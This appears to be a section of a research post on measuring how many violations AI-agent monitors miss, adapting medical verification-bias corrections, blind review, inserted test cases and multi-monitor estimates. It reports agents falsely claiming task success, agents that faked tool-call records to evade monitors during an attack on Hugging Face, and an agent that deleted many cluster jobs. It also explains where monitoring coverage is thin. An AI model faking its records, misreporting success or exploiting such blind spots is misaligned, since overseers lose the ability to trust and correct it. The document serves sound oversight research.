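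Detectors of false reports by real agents have the same difficulty. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests a simple classifier on runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents, where some agents claim a success they didn't achieve. When the classifier flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, half of its flags are right, and it catches 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best language-model judge. Those figures imply that about 7% of the runs contained a false claim. If only 1% of runs did and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, about 12% of its flags would be right.

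The developers can measure the share of alarms that are correct by reviewing the alarms. They can't measure the true-positive rate that way, because nobody looks at the 6,480 unflagged reports. The reviewers would find the same 55 violations whether the monitor had missed none or a thousand, and a true-positive rate calculated from the reviewed cases alone would be 55 out of 55, or 100%, either way. If the number of confirmed violations falls, the agent may be lying less or the monitor may be missing more.

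### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. If only patients with a positive screening test have a biopsy, nobody learns how many patients with a negative test have the disease, and the test seems to miss fewer cases than it does.

*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes an early correction by Begg and Greenes, which requires that some patients who test negative also have the definitive examination. For each test result, researchers calculate the share of examined patients who have the disease, then apply that share to all patients with the same result.

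For a monitor, let F be the share of all reports that it flags, c the share of reviewed alarms that are right, and m the share of reviewed unflagged reports that turn out to be false. Then

true-positive rate = F × c / [F × c + (1 − F) × m]

The numerator is the share of all reports that are both false and flagged, and the denominator is the share that are false. Reviewing the flagged reports gives c but not m.

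### Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases

Suppose the developers review all the alarms and also re-run the tests for 300 unflagged reports, which they choose at random. The 6,480 unflagged reports contain 45 misses, so a sample of 300 contains about two on average. The developers checked 300 of 6,480, so each miss they find stands for 6,480/300, or 21.6. If they find two,

estimated misses = 2 × 21.6 = 43

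estimated true-positive rate = 55 / (55 + 43) = 56%

This is the same calculation as the Begg and Greenes correction, with counts instead of shares. If the developers had reviewed only a tenth of the alarms, each confirmed alarm would count as 10.

The estimate is close to the true 55%, but a sample of 300 often gives a very different answer:

| Misses in the sample | How often this happens | Estimated misses | Estimated true-positive rate |
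|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 26% | 22 | 72% |
| 2 | 28% | 43 | 56% |
| 3 | 19% | 65 | 46% |
| 4 | 10% | 86 | 39% |
| 5 or more | 6% | 108 or more | 34% or less |

Even after finding two misses, the developers could say with 95% confidence only that the true-positive rate is between 26% and 91%. To cut the margin of error to about 10 points, they would have to check about 2,200 unflagged reports, a third of the total.

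Medical studies have the same problem. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* gives examples in which 40 patients with a normal scan have a biopsy anyway. The corrected true-positive rate is 100% if none of them has the disease, 87% if one does, 77% if two do and 57% if five do. A single patient can therefore change the rate by 13 percentage points.

When a sample contains no misses, the developers can set an upper limit on the share of misses among unflagged cases, as they would for false alarms. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3 divided by the number of cases reviewed. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of language models that check answers against source documents, applies the rule to a small sample of answers that its judges had passed and gets a limit of about 10%. A monitor could be within that limit and still miss most violations.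 If 10% of the coding agent's 6,480 unflagged reports were false, the monitor would have missed 648 violations and caught 55, a true-positive rate of 8%.

The share of unflagged cases that are violations is easy to confuse with the share of violations that the monitor misses. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) examines whether AI agents disclose details about their owners in online posts. Annotators checked 361 posts that a language model had classified as harmless and found 6 disclosures. The paper calls this a false-negative rate of 1.7%, but it is the share of posts classified as harmless that were disclosures. In the coding-agent example, the same mistake would give a miss rate of 45/6,480, or 0.7%, for a monitor that misses 45% of violations.

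Developers can try to find more misses by sampling suspicious cases more heavily. Mohl and colleagues aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, because a purely random sample would have contained very few real violations. They still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of the true-positive rate had wide intervals.

The gain can also be smaller than it looks. Suppose the 1,000 unflagged reports with the highest suspicion scores contain 30 of the 45 misses. The best split of 300 reviews takes about 110 from that group and 190 from the rest, and its standard error is only about 15% lower than a simple random sample's. Taking 200 from the suspicious group finds more misses but doesn't improve on the random sample's estimate, because only 100 reviews are left for the other 5,480 reports and each miss found there counts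 as about 55.

Begg and Greenes's method also assumes that the test result alone determines which cases get checked. The assumption fails if developers look at unflagged sessions because a user complained. Those sessions probably contain far more violations than a random sample, so weighting each one by 21.6 would greatly overstate the number of misses. If the developers review every complaint, they should count each violation in the complaint group once and sample the remaining unflagged sessions separately.

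Finally, the reviewers must be able to recognise a miss. If they read only the transcript, their labels would be circular, and a transcript can also be false. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 learned to fake their tool calls, so the recorded commands and outputs no longer matched what the agents did. Reviewers of such an agent need records it can't alter.

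### Hiding the verdict from reviewers

Even a reviewer with good evidence can reintroduce leakage by looking at the monitor's verdict first. A reviewer who knows that the monitor passed a session may skim it, and one who reads the monitor's explanation of an alarm may accept a weak case. The monitor's output then influences the label that developers use to score the monitor.

Small effects on the reviewers can change the estimate a lot. Suppose reviewers who see the verdict overlook half of the misses they would otherwise have found. On average, the estimated number of misses falls from 45 to 22.5, and the estimated true-positive rate rises from the correct 55% to 55/77.5, or 71%. If they also wrongly confirm 1% of the 3,465 false alarms, they count 90 correct alarms instead of 55, and the estimate rises to 90/112.5, or 80%.

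Blind review keeps the monitor's output from influencing the reviewers' decisions. Someone other than the reviewers mixes flagged and unflagged cases in one randomly ordered queue, removes the monitor's verdict, suspicion score and explanation, and makes sure the file names and layout don't reveal the verdict. Reviewers get the same evidence and the same amount of time for every case, and record their decisions before seeing the monitor's output. If they later change a decision, the developers keep both versions and use the first for the estimate.

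Blind review is slower because reviewers can't use the monitor's explanation, which often points to the relevant step in a long transcript. Urgent alarms also can't wait for a blind review. The developers can handle them in the usual way and give the same cases to a second reviewer who hasn't seen the monitor's verdict. Only the cases that go into the estimate need blind review.

Using human review to estimate performance won't correct errors that the reviewers and monitor share, or a definition of a violation that differs from the monitor's task. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, the labels recorded whether an answer repeated one specific false claim, while the judges were supposed to flag any factual error. When people reviewed 25 flags that the labels counted as false alarms, they found that 22 correctly identified some other error, 2 were counted as false alarms because of labeling mistakes, and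 1 was unclear. Reviewers and monitor should work from the same written definition of a violation.

### Inserting cases with known labels

When real violations are rare, developers can add their own. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software occasionally adds a picture of a bomb or another forbidden item to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The airport knows which images have an added threat, so it can count how many of these threats a security officer finds, as *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* explains.

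For the coding agent, the developers could mix 100 sessions, each containing a known false report, into the ordinary traffic. If the monitor flags 55 of them, the developers would estimate a true-positive rate of 55%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. A random audit would need about 2,200 reviews to reach the same precision.

The method assumes that the monitor is as likely to catch an inserted violation as a real one. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, note that some projected images look artificial, which may undermine the method. An officer could respond to the artificial look instead of the bomb. Inserted transcripts have the same weakness if their author's habits show in the wording. Reusing real violations avoids the artificial wording, but if the developers found them through past alarms,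 a monitor has already caught all of them. Violations found in random audits are better, but there will be few of them.

Inserted cases can also change how human reviewers behave. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so reviewers who see an inserted violation every day may become more alert than they would be with real ones alone. A monitor that evaluates each session separately doesn't have this problem, because its output doesn't depend on how common violations are in other sessions.

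Inserted cases should go through every stage that a real session does, including any filter between the monitor and the reviewers. Someone also has to keep a secret list of them, so that nobody shuts down a system over an invented attack. The cases can't show how common real violations are, so developers who want to know how many the monitor misses still need an audit.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement between monitors

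Another approach is to run a second monitor. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* is about patients who take two tests and have a definitive examination only if at least one is positive. Similarly, with two monitors, the developers review every report that either one flags.

If the monitors miss violations independently of each other, the second monitor's confirmed catches work like a random sample of all violations, and the share of them that the first monitor also caught is an estimate of its true-positive rate. Suppose the first catches 55 of 100 false reports and the second catches 60. The table shows what happens when their misses are independent and when they tend to miss the same reports:

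| False reports | Independent misses | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors flag | 33 | 45 |
| Only the first flags | 22 | 10 |
| Only the second flags | 27 | 15 |
| Neither flags, so nobody reviews | 18 | 30 |
| Estimate for the first monitor | 33/60 = 55% | 45/60 = 75% |

In the last column, the estimate is 20 points too high. The reviewers can't detect the error because nobody reads the 30 reports that would reveal it.

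*Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate error rates without any definitive examination. The method requires two tests and two populations with different rates of the disease. For monitors, the populations could be two software projects, where false reports are more common in one than in the other.

There are six unknowns: a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate for each monitor, and the share of false reports in each project. Every report in a project falls into one of four groups, depending on whether both monitors flag it, only the first does, only the second does or neither does. The four shares add up to 1, so each project supplies three independent numbers, and two projects supply six. If p is the share of false reports in a project, the equation for the first group is

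share both flag = p × TPR₁ × TPR₂ + (1 − p) × FPR₁ × FPR₂

and the other groups have similar equations. Six equations are enough to find six unknowns, provided that the developers also assume the monitors do better than guessing (otherwise a second solution exists, with "true" and "false" swapped). A single project would leave five unknowns and only three numbers. Two projects with the same share of false reports would be no better than one, because the second would repeat the first.

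The multiplication in the equation is valid only if the monitors' errors are independent once we know whether the report is true. For example, if both monitors are the same model with the same instructions, they always agree, and the equations give each monitor a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0%, whatever their real accuracy. Solving for the six unknowns uses all six numbers, so no data are left to check whether the errors are independent.

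Each monitor's error rates must also be the same in both populations, as *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) points out. They may differ, because a project with more failing tests may also have failures that are harder to spot.

Rare violations make the method fragile even when the assumptions are nearly true. If two independent monitors both had the invented monitor's error rates, they would both flag about 1,243 of the 10,000 reports, and only about 30 of those would be false alarms. A slight tendency to raise the same false alarms could easily add more than 30 to that count.

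Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that handles many observers. It starts by guessing each case's label, for example from the majority verdict, and uses those labels to estimate how often each observer is wrong. It then recalculates the probability of each label, giving more weight to the more reliable observers, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Three monitors are enough in a single population, since there are seven unknowns and the eight possible patterns of verdicts supply seven independent numbers. But the method usually assumes that the monitors' errors are independent given the true label, so if most of them miss the same violations, the monitor that catches those violations will look unreliable.

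Developers therefore shouldn't use two prompts for one language model as their two monitors. A text monitor and a check of network logs would be better because they use different evidence, although a skilful attacker might evade both.

### Combining machine labels with a few human ones

A language model can label all 6,480 unflagged reports, and people can check some of its labels. Without that check, the machine labels can give a badly wrong count. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which estimates how much online content breaks a platform's rules, gives an approximate formula for the error. If θ is the true share of violations, r the labeller's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate, then

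relative error ≈ f/θ − (1 − r + f)

Suppose the labelling model finds 35 of the 45 misses but also marks 65 of the 6,435 true reports as false. Then θ is 0.69%, r is 78% and f is 1%, so the relative error is 1.45 − 0.23, or +122%. The model counts 100 misses when there are 45. For rare violations, f/θ is usually the larger term, so a false-positive rate of 1% can distort the estimate more than overlooking many of the violations.

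Statisticians have a method for combining the two kinds of label, which they call prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample, and the developers use the average disagreement in that sample to correct the machine total:

estimated misses = machine total + 6,480 × average of (human label − machine label)

where a label is 1 for a false report and 0 for a true one. Suppose a better model marks 41 unflagged reports as false. If people check 300 and disagree about only one, which the model had overlooked, the estimate is 41 + 21.6, or about 63.

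The correction removes the model's bias on average, whatever kind of mistakes it makes, but it assumes that the sample is random and that the human labels are right. It can also make the estimate less precise. The uncertainty now comes from cases where the two labels differ, so the machine labels help only if those cases are rarer than the misses themselves:

| Labelling model | Misses found | True reports wrongly marked | Value of 300 human checks |
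|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 35 of 45 | 6 | About 840 ordinary checks |
| Less accurate | 35 of 45 | 65 | About 180 ordinary checks |

The accurate model makes 16 mistakes, including the 10 misses it overlooks, and the less accurate one makes 75. With the second model, the developers would do better to ignore the machine labels. A refinement limits the harm by giving the machine labels a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well they match the human labels. But the choice of weight is uncertain when the sample contains only two misses.

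### What AI developers report about misses

AI developers now face these problems with monitors of their own internal agents. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), examines how developers measure offline monitors, which review actions after an agent has taken them. GovAI found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published information about theirs. Both use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts of harmful actions a misaligned agent might take, and count how many the monitor flags. This is the method of inserted cases, and it carries the same risk that the attacks don't resemble real ones.

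GovAI concludes that outsiders can't assess how well either company's monitoring works overall. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the attacks but not how many of those reach a person, although later filters can discard them. To see why this matters, suppose a company monitors 80% of sessions, its monitor flags 55% of the violations in them, a filter keeps half of those and reviewers escalate 90% of what they get. Then

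share of violations escalated = 0.8 × 0.55 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 20%

OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have flagged independently. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The employees are effectively the second monitor in the two-monitor estimate, so the 100% detection rate applies to all violations only if the ones employees find are no easier for the monitor to detect than the rest.

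GovAI recommends that companies report:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor in each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human reviewers
- the share of those attacks that the reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection.

It also recommends that they make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they fear. If they followed the recommendations, outsiders would have most of the terms in the calculation above. The recommendations don't include a random audit of unflagged activity. That is understandable for sabotage, which may be so rare that an audit of practical size would find none. But an audit could still expose common violations that nobody thought to simulate.

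Some figures on coverage have since appeared. A commentary called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists how much of Anthropic's internal traffic the monitors read, according to the company's report on February to July:

| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent software | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
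| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

According to the commentary, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at a rate of 0.2%. At that rate, even a perfect monitor would catch only one in 500 violations if each was confined to a single transcript. About 1,500 such violations would have to occur for the chance of sampling at least one to reach 95%.

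Other activity was not monitored at all. The commentary describes an agent on a sensitive computing cluster that deleted a large number of jobs, which people discovered only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI's monitors also missed the Hugging Face attack because they didn't run on the evaluations involved. In both cases, the monitor's true-positive rate on the transcripts it reads is irrelevant. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, so the rates in the table may be out of date.

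Incidents found late show only part of what monitoring missed. On July 23, 2026, Anthropic began to review transcripts of its cyber evaluations, which had run without its usual monitoring, and found incidents going back to April. Such a search shows that misses occurred and how long they lasted, but if it relies on a model to flag transcripts, the model's own misses remain unknown. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a search in which Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the affected period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from testers deliberately probing for weaknesses, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in those 62. To estimate what Sonnet 5 overlooked, reviewers would also have to read a random sample of the chats it didn't flag.

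Similarly, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) states that the company hasn't measured the effectiveness of its checks for flaws in training environments and knows that they missed some problems.

A small audit would fit into the existing routine. According to the August commentary, Anthropic's researchers review about 50 suspicious transcripts a week by hand. If they also reviewed ten random unflagged transcripts a week, they would check 520 in a year. Finding no violations would put an upper bound of about 0.6%, or nearly 5,800 per million, on the share of unflagged transcripts that contain one. The audit could reveal common violations that the monitor misses, but developers would still need to insert realistic attacks to estimate how often it catches rare ones.
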